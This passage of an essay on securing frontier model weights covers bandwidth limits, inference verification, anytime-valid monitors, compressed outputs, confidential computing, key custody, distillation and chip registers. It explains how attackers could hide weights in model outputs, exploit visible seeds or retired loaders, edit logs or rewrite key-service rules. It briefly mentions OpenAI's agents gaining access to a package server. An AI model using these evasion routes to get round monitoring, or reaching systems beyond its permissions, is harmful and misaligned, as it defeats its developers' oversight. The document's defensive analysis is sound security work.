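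If the rule had survived, customs officers would have struggled to apply it. They can open a crate of chips and read the serial numbers, but someone could carry weights on a pocket-sized encrypted drive, and nothing on it would show that the data is a model, let alone how many operations went into training it. Weights sent over a network leave officers no drive to inspect. A cable carrying one terabit per second moves two terabytes in 16 seconds, mixed in with other encrypted traffic.

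Customs officers sometimes catch an insider at the airport. RAND gives the example of Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola software engineer accused of sending confidential materials to China. In 2007 officers in Chicago stopped her with more than a thousand company documents and a one-way ticket to Beijing. They could find the documents because she was carrying them, but an employee with remote access can send a model's weights without leaving home.

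A customs authority would therefore mostly learn of an export from the exporter. A company that wants to serve customers from a data centre abroad has contracts, staff and tax records there, so it has good reason to apply for a licence. Officials could then ask to see its register and check the foreign copies against the licences they had granted. Used this way, the licence extends the register across a border and mainly controls where companies choose to put their models. An insider selling a copy would not apply for a licence, so the rule would only give prosecutors another charge if they caught him.

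China has since drafted its own rules, dated October 2026, on exports of AI tools and leading models. They are still a draft, so they have no enforcement record. Chinese officials would face the same difficulty with files sent secretly. They also could not recall weights that are already public, and Chinese companies have published those of some of their strongest models, including GLM-5.2.

The effect on future models depends largely on whether the final rules count publication as an export. If they do, Chinese officials could enforce them far more easily against companies than against smugglers, because a company publishes its weights under its own name on a public website. The American rule exempted publication. A ban on publishing would still leave the weights on the company's servers, where any employee with sufficient access could copy them.

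## Measuring what leaves: data limits and checked outputs

A register can't show that an insider has copied a model's weights. But if he sends the copy over a network, the developer can measure the large amount of data leaving the building. If the machines that hold a two-terabyte model send out 50 gigabytes on a normal day and sent 900 gigabytes last night, the security team has something to investigate. As with a nuclear plant's material balance, a theft changes a number that the custodian can check, but here the number measures outgoing traffic, not remaining stock.

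### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures that include controls on outgoing bandwidth, two-party authorisation, and restrictions on the software that staff computers can run. The company said the measures were meant to protect the weights from non-state attackers.

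Anthropic's shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, explains why the limits help. Weights are so large that sending them out uses an unusual amount of bandwidth, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic expected its limits to eventually become low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of the network would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025. Setting the limits also forced the company to learn what data was leaving its systems, knowledge the CIA lacked about its own systems after Vault 7.

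A traffic limit works on insiders as well as hackers because it applies no matter who sends the data. It suits the research staff whom RAND would let run their own code on the weights, since most need only results, such as test scores and charts. A researcher limited to one gigabyte a day would need almost three years to send out a 1.05-terabyte model, the size used in the hardware examples above.

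Anthropic has since taken part in research on making limits tighter. Keri Warr, who works there, co-wrote all three of the papers discussed below.

### Why a low limit fails for a public service

The text a service sends to millions of users is often part of hundreds of gigabytes a day of traffic in and out of a data centre, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Suppose a service sends its users 1 terabyte of answers a day, or 500 billion tokens at two bytes each. A daily limit on outgoing data would have to be at least 1 terabyte, and at that limit a 1.05-terabyte model could leave in about 25 hours.

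The developer could watch for unusual volume instead. But if daily traffic normally varies by 10%, an extra 50 gigabytes a day won't stand out, and a thief could copy the whole model in three weeks. The developer also sends weights out for good reasons, for example to a new data centre, so at least one route has to carry terabytes. Since a traffic limit can't protect that route, the developer could protect it by requiring two people to approve transfers.

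A thief who controls the server that generates the answers could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary replies, a practice known as steganography, without adding any traffic. Simple filters look for long runs of digits or improbable text, but Rinberg and colleagues consider them easy to evade.

### Recomputing a sample of the answers

The developer has the model, so unlike a customs officer looking at encrypted traffic, it can work out what the model should have written. Rinberg and colleagues use this to check answers for hidden data, a technique called inference verification.

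For each token of an answer, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting number called the seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed can repeat the draw and should get the same token. If a server follows this procedure, the model, question and seed determine its output, so it can't hide a message in the choice of tokens.

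Two machines that both run the model without tampering sometimes produce different outputs. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which changes with how many requests a chip is handling at once. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. In the team's experiments, this could happen at about 2% of tokens.

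The check works like this:

1. A logging system records every question, its answer and the seed.
2. An isolated verification server, with its own trusted copy of the model, picks answers at random and recomputes them.
3. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server was to produce that token from that seed, allowing for rounding.
4. It classes the token as safe if it was likely. An unlikely token counts as suspicious if it was among the model's top few candidates (eight, in the team's main result), and as dangerous if it was not.
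5. Security staff investigate when the discrepancies pass a set level.

Checking an answer takes less work than writing it because the verification server already has the whole text and can process all the tokens at once. Chips typically handle text three to ten times faster that way. The server can also check just a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and 12,460 checks have the same chance of including at least 100. Sampling works only if a thief can't predict which answers the server will pick.

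### Bounding the leak in bits

Machines that are working correctly sometimes choose different tokens, which gives a dishonest server some room to hide data in its choices. The team measured how much. If only one token is acceptable, the server's choice conveys nothing. A choice between two acceptable tokens can convey one bit, and a choice among eight can convey three. A free choice from the whole vocabulary would convey about 16 bits. If 2% of tokens had two acceptable options and the rest had one, the average would be 0.02 bits a token, or about 0.13% of the 16.

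The team tested four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. Each answered 500 questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations, with up to 500 tokens per answer. For the largest model, the hidden data that could get past the checks was less than 0.5% of the total, or about 0.08 bits a token. A thief would therefore need at least 200 times as long to steal the weights as with no checks.

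The team calculated this ceiling from the tokens that the check would accept, without testing it against a real attack, and expects actual leaks to be much smaller. But the figure comes from models far smaller than a leading company's, in a controlled setting. When the researchers sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers continued identically at about 95% of the points they recorded, compared with 99.8% for a Llama model on their own machines. Answers from a busy commercial service probably vary more, which would give an attacker more room to hide data. The team also left open whether an attacker could find questions that produce unusually many near-ties.

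### Five gigabytes a day

In the service that sends out 1 terabyte a day, 0.5% of the output could carry up to 5 gigabytes of hidden data a day. At that rate, sending out a 1.05-terabyte model would take 210 days.

Rounding differences limit this check much as measurement error limits a nuclear material balance. At the reprocessing plant described earlier, the smallest loss the balance could reliably detect was 264 kg. In both cases, the amount that can go undetected grows with throughput. If a service sent out 10 terabytes a day, 50 gigabytes a day could leave undetected, and the 210 days would shrink to 21.

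The developer is in a better position than the plant, though, because weights are so large. A bomb takes only a thousandth of the plant's yearly throughput, while a full copy of the model is more than a day of the developer's traffic. The undetectable leak still adds up to about 1.7 copies a year, and a thief needs only one, so the check delays theft but doesn't prevent it.

Whether 210 days is long enough depends on what the intruder wants the model for. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a model leaked over months or years may no longer be valuable by the time the leak is complete. That is true for a rival company that wants to compete with the best models on sale, but less true for a group that wants help making a weapon, because the advice in an old model doesn't get worse. In either case, the developer gains months to detect the intruder by other means.

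However, a plant's material balance covers more than inference verification does. It can reveal missing plutonium regardless of how it left, while inference verification checks only the answers sent to users. The plant can also remeasure its stock later with better instruments, but a developer can recheck old answers only if it kept them and the seeds used to generate them, and many customers would rather it deleted their conversations.

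### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues leave users of their method to decide how many odd tokens should set off an alarm. In one place they put the share of honest tokens wrongly flagged at below 10⁻², and in another at 10⁻² per cent, a hundredfold difference. Even at the lower rate, a service that checked one answer in 10,000 would get 5,000 false flags a day, far too many for staff to investigate.

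*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a rule for combining the flags. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the server is dishonest. The odds are set so that the gambler gains nothing on average if the server is honest. In that case, the chance of ever reaching $200 is at most one in 200, however long the gambler plays, so a balance of $200 is good evidence of dishonesty.

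When the researchers recomputed honest answers, between 41% and 87% contained at least one token that didn't match, so the monitor has to distinguish these normal mismatches from suspicious ones. It does this by checking how close the candidate tokens were, since rounding easily changes which one is chosen when two are nearly tied, but rarely when one is far ahead. Before monitoring starts, the developer collects answers from a trusted server and measures how often each kind of mismatch occurs.

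Suppose 10% of honest answers contain a mismatch at a point where the winner was well ahead. The monitor might multiply its balance by 5 after each such answer and by 5/9 after every other answer. With an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9, which is exactly 1. If an attack raises the share to half, then after ten answers, five of them with such a mismatch, the balance will be about $165, and the next such mismatch will take it past $200. The real monitor adjusts the size of its bets as it goes and runs seven of these games at once, each with a different definition of "well ahead". Allowing for mistakes in the initial measurement, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the whole life of the system.

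The team tested four open-weight models by simulating 1,000 sequences of 250 answers for each attack. The attacker couldn't see the seed in the easier case but could in the harder one, which let him keep his changes to places where honest machines also disagree.

| Model | Seed hidden: typical number of answers before the alarm | Seed visible: highest leak tested, in bits a token | Seed visible: sequences that set off the alarm |
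|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

With the seed hidden, the monitor caught every attack and raised no false alarms. A service that checked 100,000 answers a day would complete 14 checks in about 12 seconds. If only one server in a thousand were dishonest, the monitor would need a separate record for each server to find the dishonest one quickly. A thousand records, each with up to a 1% chance of a false alarm, could produce about ten false alarms, which staff could manage.

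The researchers also tested the simplest way to use the 2025 method, which Rinberg and colleagues had not recommended: raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. The alarm went off in at least 98% of the honest sequences and missed every attack with a hidden seed, because the altered tokens were classed as suspicious rather than dangerous. Those attacks leaked 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, more than the 0.08 that a 0.5% ceiling allows. The ceiling therefore seems to hold only if someone also notices when suspicious tokens become more common than usual.

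With the seed visible, the results were much worse for the last two models in the table. Even without tampering, repeated runs of these models give different outputs more often, so an attacker can hide more data in the differences, much as Smirnov hid his thefts within the allowance for losses at Luch. At 0.03 bits a token, the example service would leak about 1.9 gigabytes a day, and a 1.05-terabyte copy of the weights would take about 550 days. That delay is useful, but passwords and encryption keys are small enough to leak almost immediately.

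Developers can make the harder attack less likely by keeping the seed on a separate machine from the one that runs the model. They also need to repeat the initial measurement whenever the model, the hardware or the mix of questions changes. An intruder already present during that measurement would make his leak look normal.

### Shorter answers and tighter limits

A developer could also reduce the traffic it has to allow by compressing the model's answers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, studied how small these answers can become. Text compresses well when the sender and receiver have the same language model, because the model predicts each next word and the sender transmits only what the receiver needs to correct the predictions. With a small model adapted to the topic of the conversation, answers shrank to about 10% of their original size. When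 the researchers had the model rewrite its answers to maths problems as briefly as possible before compressing them, the size fell to about 4%.

Their most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its draft. A large model answers them, and the small model revises the draft into the text that the user sees. The small model runs on a server outside the building that holds the large model, so only the ten answers, one bit each, have to leave the building.

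The table applies these ratios to the service that sends out 1 terabyte a day. It assumes that the developer sets the limit at exactly the traffic the service needs, and that a thief has taken over the servers and uses the full limit.

| Form in which answers leave | Traffic a day | Days to send a 1.05 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 1 TB | 1 |
| Compressed, with every word kept | 100 GB | 10.5 |
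| Rewritten briefly, then compressed | 39 GB | 27 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.6 to 3.7 GB | 284 to 1,750 |

These delays don't depend on anyone checking the answers, so they would still hold if the verification server failed. Rinberg and colleagues add that researchers are looking for more compressible forms of weights. Finding them would shorten every delay calculated here.

Lossless compression doesn't reduce the 5 gigabytes that could be hidden in the wording, because the user still receives the same words. It also requires the compressing and decompressing machines to make identical predictions, so the rounding differences that complicate inference verification can make a message impossible to decode.

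The user loses a lot of quality with the ten-question method. The tests used Anthropic's Haiku as the small model and its stronger Opus as the large one. Among problems that Haiku got wrong and a stronger model got right, the method fixed 23 to 72% on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones. But much of the gain came from Haiku rethinking its own work. On one set of school maths problems, the method fixed 23% with Opus answering the questions and 19% with Haiku answering them itself. The 72% came from only 12 problems, of which Haiku alone fixed 67%. Opus could also see the correct solutions when it answered, which it could not do in ordinary use.

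A customer who paid for the large model would therefore get something closer to the small one. The researchers suggest stricter limits for more capable models, with the most capable giving only yes-or-no answers. That restriction might be acceptable for a model too dangerous to offer any other way, but few companies would accept it for their main product.

### Disks, other exits and the person who runs the check

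None of these limits stops someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and the 2025 paper by Rinberg and colleagues explicitly excludes physical theft. Preventing it requires controls on removable drives, which failed at the CIA, and searches at the door, which Luch didn't have.

The weights also sit on machines that don't serve users, such as backup servers and the computers on which engineers retrain models. Each machine needs its own limit on outgoing data, because a thief blocked by a strict limit on the public service would try the others. If the backups are encrypted, a thief who already had a copy would need only the key. A key is a few dozen bytes, too small for a data limit to stop, so developers have to guard it by other means.

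An insider who runs the checking system is harder to deal with. The method assumes that the logs are complete, the verification server is trustworthy, and nobody can influence the seeds or predict the sample. An administrator who could edit the logs could replace a doctored answer with the one the model should have written, and the check would find nothing wrong. Smirnov was in the same position, since he both weighed the uranium and kept the accounts for it.

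The researchers suggest using several verification servers, each run by a separate team, and logs linked by hashes so that any later change to an entry can be detected. An insider would then need accomplices on each team, but could still defeat the check by controlling the logging system and recording false answers from the start. The staff who run the model should therefore have no access to the logging system.

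The verification server also needs a copy of the weights, which adds another entry to the register and another target for thieves. But it needs to send out little data. If its results fit in 10 megabytes a day and the network blocked anything beyond that, sending out the whole model would take almost 290 years.

### Distillation, which passes every check

An outsider can obtain some of a model's ability by distilling it, without taking any weights. The verification server would approve every answer collected as training material, because each is exactly what the strong model should have written. The volume is also small, since ten billion tokens take up 20 gigabytes, or about half an hour of the example service's traffic.

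In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of distilling US companies' AI models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly shared subscriptions bought in bulk and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks.

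Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But they also date R1's release to early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The mistake doesn't refute the broader accusation, but it is a reason for caution about the details.

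NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their full allowance, and share what they learn with each other. They also recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training material. A company that did this while also recomputing its answers would have to build the same changes into its verification server, or the changed answers would look like a leak.

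Chinese officials responded to the complaint at talks in Chengdu in July, two months before the advisory. According to a US official cited in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times from November 2026, they defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is legal, and developers elsewhere use it too, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing ones.

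People also disagree about how much distillation explains Chinese models' progress. The same official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Distillation gives a developer only part of the original model's ability and still requires chips to train the new model. A thief with the weights gets the whole model at once, including skills that nobody thought to ask about. A state with enough chips would therefore still have good reason to recruit an insider.

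## Encrypted weights that run only on approved chips

With confidential computing, a developer accepts that somebody may copy the weights file and tries to make the copy useless, whereas limits on outgoing data are meant to stop the file from leaving. The developer encrypts the weights and arranges for only approved chips, running approved software, to receive the key. It then has to guard a 32-byte key instead of many copies of a two-terabyte file.

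### How a chip gets the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design in some detail. Pattern Labs is a security company that now calls itself Irregular. The design is for a developer that runs its model on a cloud company's servers and doesn't want the cloud company's staff, or anyone who has broken into the servers, to read the weights. It has six steps:

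1. The developer encrypts the finished weights and puts the encrypted file in cloud storage. The key stays with a key service, a separate system that releases keys according to rules the developer sets.
2. A server starts a small program, the loader, in a protected region of the machine. The hardware prevents everything else on the machine, including the operating system, from reading that region's memory.
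3. The hardware calculates a hash of the loader and signs a statement containing it. This signed statement is the attestation. It also contains a public key that the loader has just generated. Anyone can lock a message with this public key, but only the loader can unlock it.
4. The key service checks that the signature traces back to the hardware's maker and that the hash is on the developer's approved list.
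5. If both checks pass, the key service locks the weights' key with the loader's public key and sends it.
6. The loader unlocks the key, decrypts the weights inside the protected region and starts answering questions.

The AI chips that do the arithmetic need the same protection. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key that no software can read into each chip during manufacture. An NVIDIA service checks signed reports from the chip and the server's main processor against a list of known good states. The weights travel encrypted from the main processor to the AI chips and between AI chips.

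The loader itself contains no secrets, so the developer can let outsiders inspect it.

### The cost in speed

Two teams measured the slowdown in mid-2026. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran two small models on a single H100, an older Nvidia chip, in Google's cloud. They report throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided the loss by the slower, protected throughput. Relative to unprotected throughput, their raw numbers show drops of 15.0% and 17.5%. The published percentages are the extra capacity a developer would need to make up the loss.

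Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a newer chip, the B200, and found that the cost depends heavily on the software:

| Setup on B200 chips | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|
| One chip, serving software as shipped | 35 to 39% |
| One chip, patched software | under 1% |
| Four chips, a model with 229 billion parameters | about 1.5% |
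| Eight chips, the same model | about 3% |
| Eight chips, training | 10 to 13% |

The arithmetic runs at full speed in protected mode. The delay comes from encrypting whatever passes between the main processor and the chips, or between chips. In one synthetic test, a step that sent 181 separate jobs to the chip took 2.6 milliseconds normally and 6.4 in protected mode. With the jobs bundled into one, the step took 2.5 milliseconds normally and 2.6 in protected mode.

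Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in this technology, but NVIDIA also claims up to 98% of normal speed. A developer that serves its model on 100,000 chips would have to buy about 3,100 more to make up for a 3% loss of speed, and about 21,000 more for a 17.5% loss. At 3%, the lost speed is no longer a strong reason to leave the weights unprotected while the model answers users. Neither team tested whether the protection withstands an attack.

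### What developers use in 2026

IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reported in April that customers could run Gemini, Google's frontier model, in their own data centres on Nvidia chips in protected mode, though only as a preview. The announcement mostly concerns the privacy of customers' data, but IT-Online's *Nvidia brings agentic AI reasoning to Google Cloud* (2025) adds that the model's owner can also protect it against unauthorised access. Mistral had no such protection when it gave early customers the model that leaked as Miqu.

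On 21 October 2026 Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers rent whole servers from other companies and manage their own software while still protecting the model. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer, plans to add it to a service called Model Vault. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* already describes an encrypted version of that service, in which an independent Intel system checks the attestations. The goal stated in Cohere's *Security Model* is to prevent anyone, including Cohere, from reading customers' prompts and answers, which is different from keeping weights from the developer's own staff.

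OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has published an open standard called Weight Custody Manifest. It lets a developer set the conditions under which a customer's machines may decrypt the weights, and withdraw permission later. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that the standard is a developer preview. The standard's 91 public tests check the protocol's logic on synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip.

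When Anthropic announced the 2025 design, it said it was "researching and building" such technology, partly to secure its weights. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system of this kind, describes Anthropic's paper as a high-level overview with no implementation that others could deploy. It also points out that outsiders can't easily verify Google's Private AI Compute, because Google has not released the code. Anthropic may have built more than it has announced, since it removes details of its current protections from the public version of its safety roadmap. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027.

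A developer that uses several kinds of chip has to protect the weights on all of them, because a thief would target whichever machines still hold readable weights. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's own chips as well as Nvidia's, and according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's chips did not yet support confidential computing.

### Keeping a key in a safe

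Like the weights, the decryption key is a number, and anyone who can read it can copy it. Encryption therefore improves custody only if the key stays inside a device that does not reveal it.

In practice, a working key encrypts the weights, and a master key encrypts the working key. The developer can store the encrypted working key next to the weights and keep the master key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses its keys on request but does not output them. When an approved loader requests the working key, the module decrypts it and re-encrypts it so that only that loader can decrypt it.

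Unlike a file of weights, the box meets all the vault custodian's assumptions. The developer can number it, seal it, count it every month and keep it behind two locks, as the Navy did with its cipher material after Walker.

The box that holds the master key can break, so the developer also needs a backup of the key, which it can divide between two people. Suppose the key is a string of 256 bits. A machine generates 256 random bits and adds them to the key one position at a time, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. One person keeps the random string and the other keeps the sum. Adding the two strings in the same way restores the key, but either string alone fits every possible key equally well, so neither person learns anything about the key from their string.

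Key releases are also a better record of copies than a register. Ordinary logging software may miss some of the 650,000 loads a year in the earlier example of a busy service. If the stored weights are encrypted, no group of chips can load them without a key, so the key service has a record of every load.

However, a count of boxes shows only that nobody has taken one, and an insider can get the working key without taking a box if he can make it decrypt the key for him once. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that with a key service, reading the weights requires authorisation rather than knowledge of the key. The developer therefore has to guard the authorisation rules as well as the box. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when somebody needs to load the weights. That would suit a model that a few researchers load once a day, but a public service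 with 650,000 loads a year needs a key every 49 seconds on average.

### The engineer who copies the encrypted file

An engineer who can read the storage but doesn't control the software or keys gains very little by stealing the weights. He can take the whole encrypted file, but a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to guess. If he requests the key from his own machine, the key service denies the request and logs it.

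He could keep the file and wait for the key to leak or for somebody to find a weakness in the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "harvest now, decrypt later". They consider it reasonable to store encrypted weights with less protection than readable ones, so more people may be able to copy them. If the key leaks years later, everyone who kept a copy can read it.

A more resourceful engineer could look for an old loader. Suppose the developer retires a loader because of a flaw but forgets to remove its hash from the approved list. The engineer could start the old loader on an approved chip, receive the key through the normal procedure, and use the flaw to read the weights. To prevent this, the developer has to delete the hash as soon as it retires the loader. Unlike a list of copies, the list of approved loaders is short and complete, because the key service refuses any loader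 that isn't on it.

### The engineer who approves new code

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program protects the weights. An engineer who can approve code on his own could add a few lines that write the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk, then put the new version's hash on the approved list. The chip would sign an accurate report of which program it was running, the key service would release the key, and nothing in the log would look unusual.

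Pattern Labs and Anthropic's main defence is to let several parties read the source code and check that the finished program matches it. Two teams compile the same source separately and compare the results bit by bit. OPAQUE says that two independent builds of its software matched across 5,948 files. The comparison reveals tampering with the compiled program, but not a weakness that an engineer hides in the source and the reviewers miss.

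The machines that compile the loader are a target too. An intruder with the kind of access that OpenAI's agents gained to the company's package server in July 2026 could try to secretly add code to a loader before anyone calculated its hash.

How often the code changes matters a great deal, because every patch produces a new hash that somebody has to approve. Reviewers who approve a change every week under pressure to speed up the service are likely to read it less carefully than reviewers who see two changes a year. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed loader might not need frequent changes. But the serving software around the model also runs inside the protected region, and Asad and Grunseid had to patch that software to cut the slowdown from over a third to under 1%.

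Even a loader with no malicious code has to send out answers, and an attacker who used a flaw to take control of it could hide pieces of the weights in them. The limits on outgoing data are therefore still useful.

### The administrator of the key service

Whoever can edit the rules of the key service can add himself to the list of approved requesters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a thief could do this with a stolen administrator account at a cloud company. He finds the encrypted weights in storage, finds the key that protects them, changes one rule and decrypts the file. An administrator who already works for the developer could do the same with his own account.

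The developer can reduce this power by moving the key service, though each location has a different weak point:

| Where the key service runs | Who could still get the weights decrypted | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| In the cloud company's own key system | Anyone who can edit the rules, and the cloud company itself | Little, since this is the most convenient choice |
| On a machine the developer owns | Staff who control that machine | The developer has to build a secure service and check attestations correctly |
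| Inside the protected region | Whoever can approve the code that runs there | The region may lose the key when it restarts |

RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the last arrangement. The protected region generates the key, and the key never leaves it, so there are no rules for an administrator to edit. But whoever approves the code can then open the weights, so the developer should require at least two people from separate teams to agree to any change. That would stop a lone insider like Smirnov, but not two accomplices from separate teams.

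With either of the other arrangements, the log of key releases helps only if the administrator can't edit it. If the log is on a separate system, an investigator could see within minutes that somebody changed a rule and that a key went to an unfamiliar machine. The administrator would need hours to send out the readable weights at one gigabit per second, so a quick response might stop him. But if he had already copied the encrypted file home, he would need to take out only the key.

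### Training and research

All of this concerns a finished model answering questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave out training, later adjustment and research into how the model works, and they warn that insecure backups could defeat the scheme. Training normally produces the weights in readable form, so a readable copy exists before anyone encrypts them.

They suggest two ways to deal with that copy. The developer can tighten security on the training machines and destroy the readable weights after encrypting them, but as with any deletion, it can't prove that nobody copied them first. Or it can train the model inside protected hardware from the start, so that even its own staff never have the weights in readable form.

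Protected hardware slows training more than it slows answering questions. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10 to 13% loss of training speed, which would make a 100-day training run take roughly 11 to 15 days longer. Leading models train on many machines at once, but Asad and Grunseid tested eight chips in one machine and did not measure the slowdown from protecting traffic between machines.

Running only approved code would also make research harder, because researchers often want to examine individual weights, change them and run new code on them several times a day. If each experiment needs an approved hash, researchers have to wait for reviewers. If researchers can approve their own code, any of them can write a program that copies the weights out. Protected mode also deliberately disables some tools that engineers use to find out why a program is slow, because those tools could reveal what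 is in memory.

RAND's compromise, which lets researchers run their own code but caps outgoing data, would work on protected machines too. A developer could also let most researchers work on smaller models whose theft would matter less. But the few dozen people who build the strongest model would probably still need some access to readable weights. Two-person rules and searches at the door matter most for them.

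### If one readable copy escapes

Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken the protections of confidential computing chips. The chip industry does not promise complete protection. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, says it aims to make reading protected data no longer "an economically or logically viable attack". A competitor might accept that assurance, but a state that wants a leading model's weights can afford an expensive attack.

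An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can sign false statements that look genuine because, as Help Net Security points out, a valid signature doesn't show whether the key was stolen. The attacker could then pose as an approved chip anywhere, unless the key service accepts only chips on the developer's own list. If the stolen key belongs to a listed chip, the developer would need another way to detect that the request came from the wrong place, such as the proposed methods for verifying chips' locations.

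Once a readable copy gets out by any of these routes, the developer can't protect it again. The developer can change the keys, withdraw approval from a compromised chip and encrypt its next model, but those steps affect only copies that are still encrypted. The readable copy will run without a signature or a key service on any chips with enough memory.

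## Proposals to count chips instead of copies

A stolen copy of a model needs chips to run. Inspectors can count chips, because each chip is in one place and stealing one leaves an empty slot in a server. Nobody can keep count of copies, so several researchers have proposed that governments keep count of chips instead.

### Why chips suit a register

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast chips, which are physical goods, with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can easily share. The team lists four features that make compute easier to govern:

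- Large-scale training and use often take thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, so they are hard to hide.
- A supplier can keep chips from a buyer, which is much harder to do with a file.
- Officials can measure how much computing a set of chips can do, and check what the owner reports.
- A few firms dominate several stages of making the chips.

The small number of chipmakers is what matters most for a chip register. Even Horowitz and Kahn, who reject the nuclear comparison in AI Frontiers, accept that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, that it relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and that Nvidia dominates the design of those chips. An agency that counted chips as they left the factories would start with a figure that later owners had no part in producing.

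It could then calculate a balance. If factories have made 10 million AI chips, owners can show inspectors 9.8 million, and certificates prove the destruction of another 100,000, then 100,000 are missing. Inspectors count whole chips, which don't get stuck in pipes as plutonium powder does, so they avoid the measurement error that could hide 264 kg of plutonium. Unlike a register of weights, the balance also tests whether declarations are complete, because the factory total includes chips that nobody declared.

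Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring compute could expose private data and commercial secrets and concentrate power. They also recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. That exemption would protect hobbyists and universities, but would probably also cover the eight chips a thief needs to run a large stolen model.

### Shavit's chip inspections

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed an inspection scheme around a register of chips. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022 that he uses as an example.) He wanted a government to be able to check that a company, or another government, had not secretly trained a model in breach of agreed rules, such as a cap on the number of operations. The scheme has five steps:

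1. Governments monitor the chip factories and record each chip's identity number and owner in a directory, which they update when somebody resells or destroys the chip.
2. At random moments, the chip's built-in software, or firmware, pauses its work and saves the part of the model's weights that it holds in memory. It also calculates a hash of them and stores the hash where the owner can't change it.
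3. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They check the identity number, look for tampering and read the hashes, either on site or at a neutral place to which the owner sends the chips.
5. For each hash, the owner produces the matching transcript. On a small set of chips that both sides trust, cut off from any network, they re-run parts of the training to see whether it really leads to the saved weights. The inspectors learn the result without seeing the data.

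The snapshots have to be taken at random moments because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one. Inspectors also need to examine the chip itself, because an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat its protections. Most ways of defeating them damage the chip, and Shavit expects inspectors to notice. An owner might also report one long, illegal run as several short, legal ones, each starting where the last stopped. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed, so that inspectors can regenerate those weights.

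Matching saved weights to a transcript is the hardest part. Researchers had proposed similar methods, and others had found ways to fool those methods. Shavit needs a stricter test, because a cheat in his scheme knows the real transcript and may be willing to use more computing power to forge one than the training itself took. He leaves a provably secure method as an open problem. He also has no straightforward way to tell AI training from other work on the same chips, such as climate modelling, so he would exempt some chips from logging until someone finds one.

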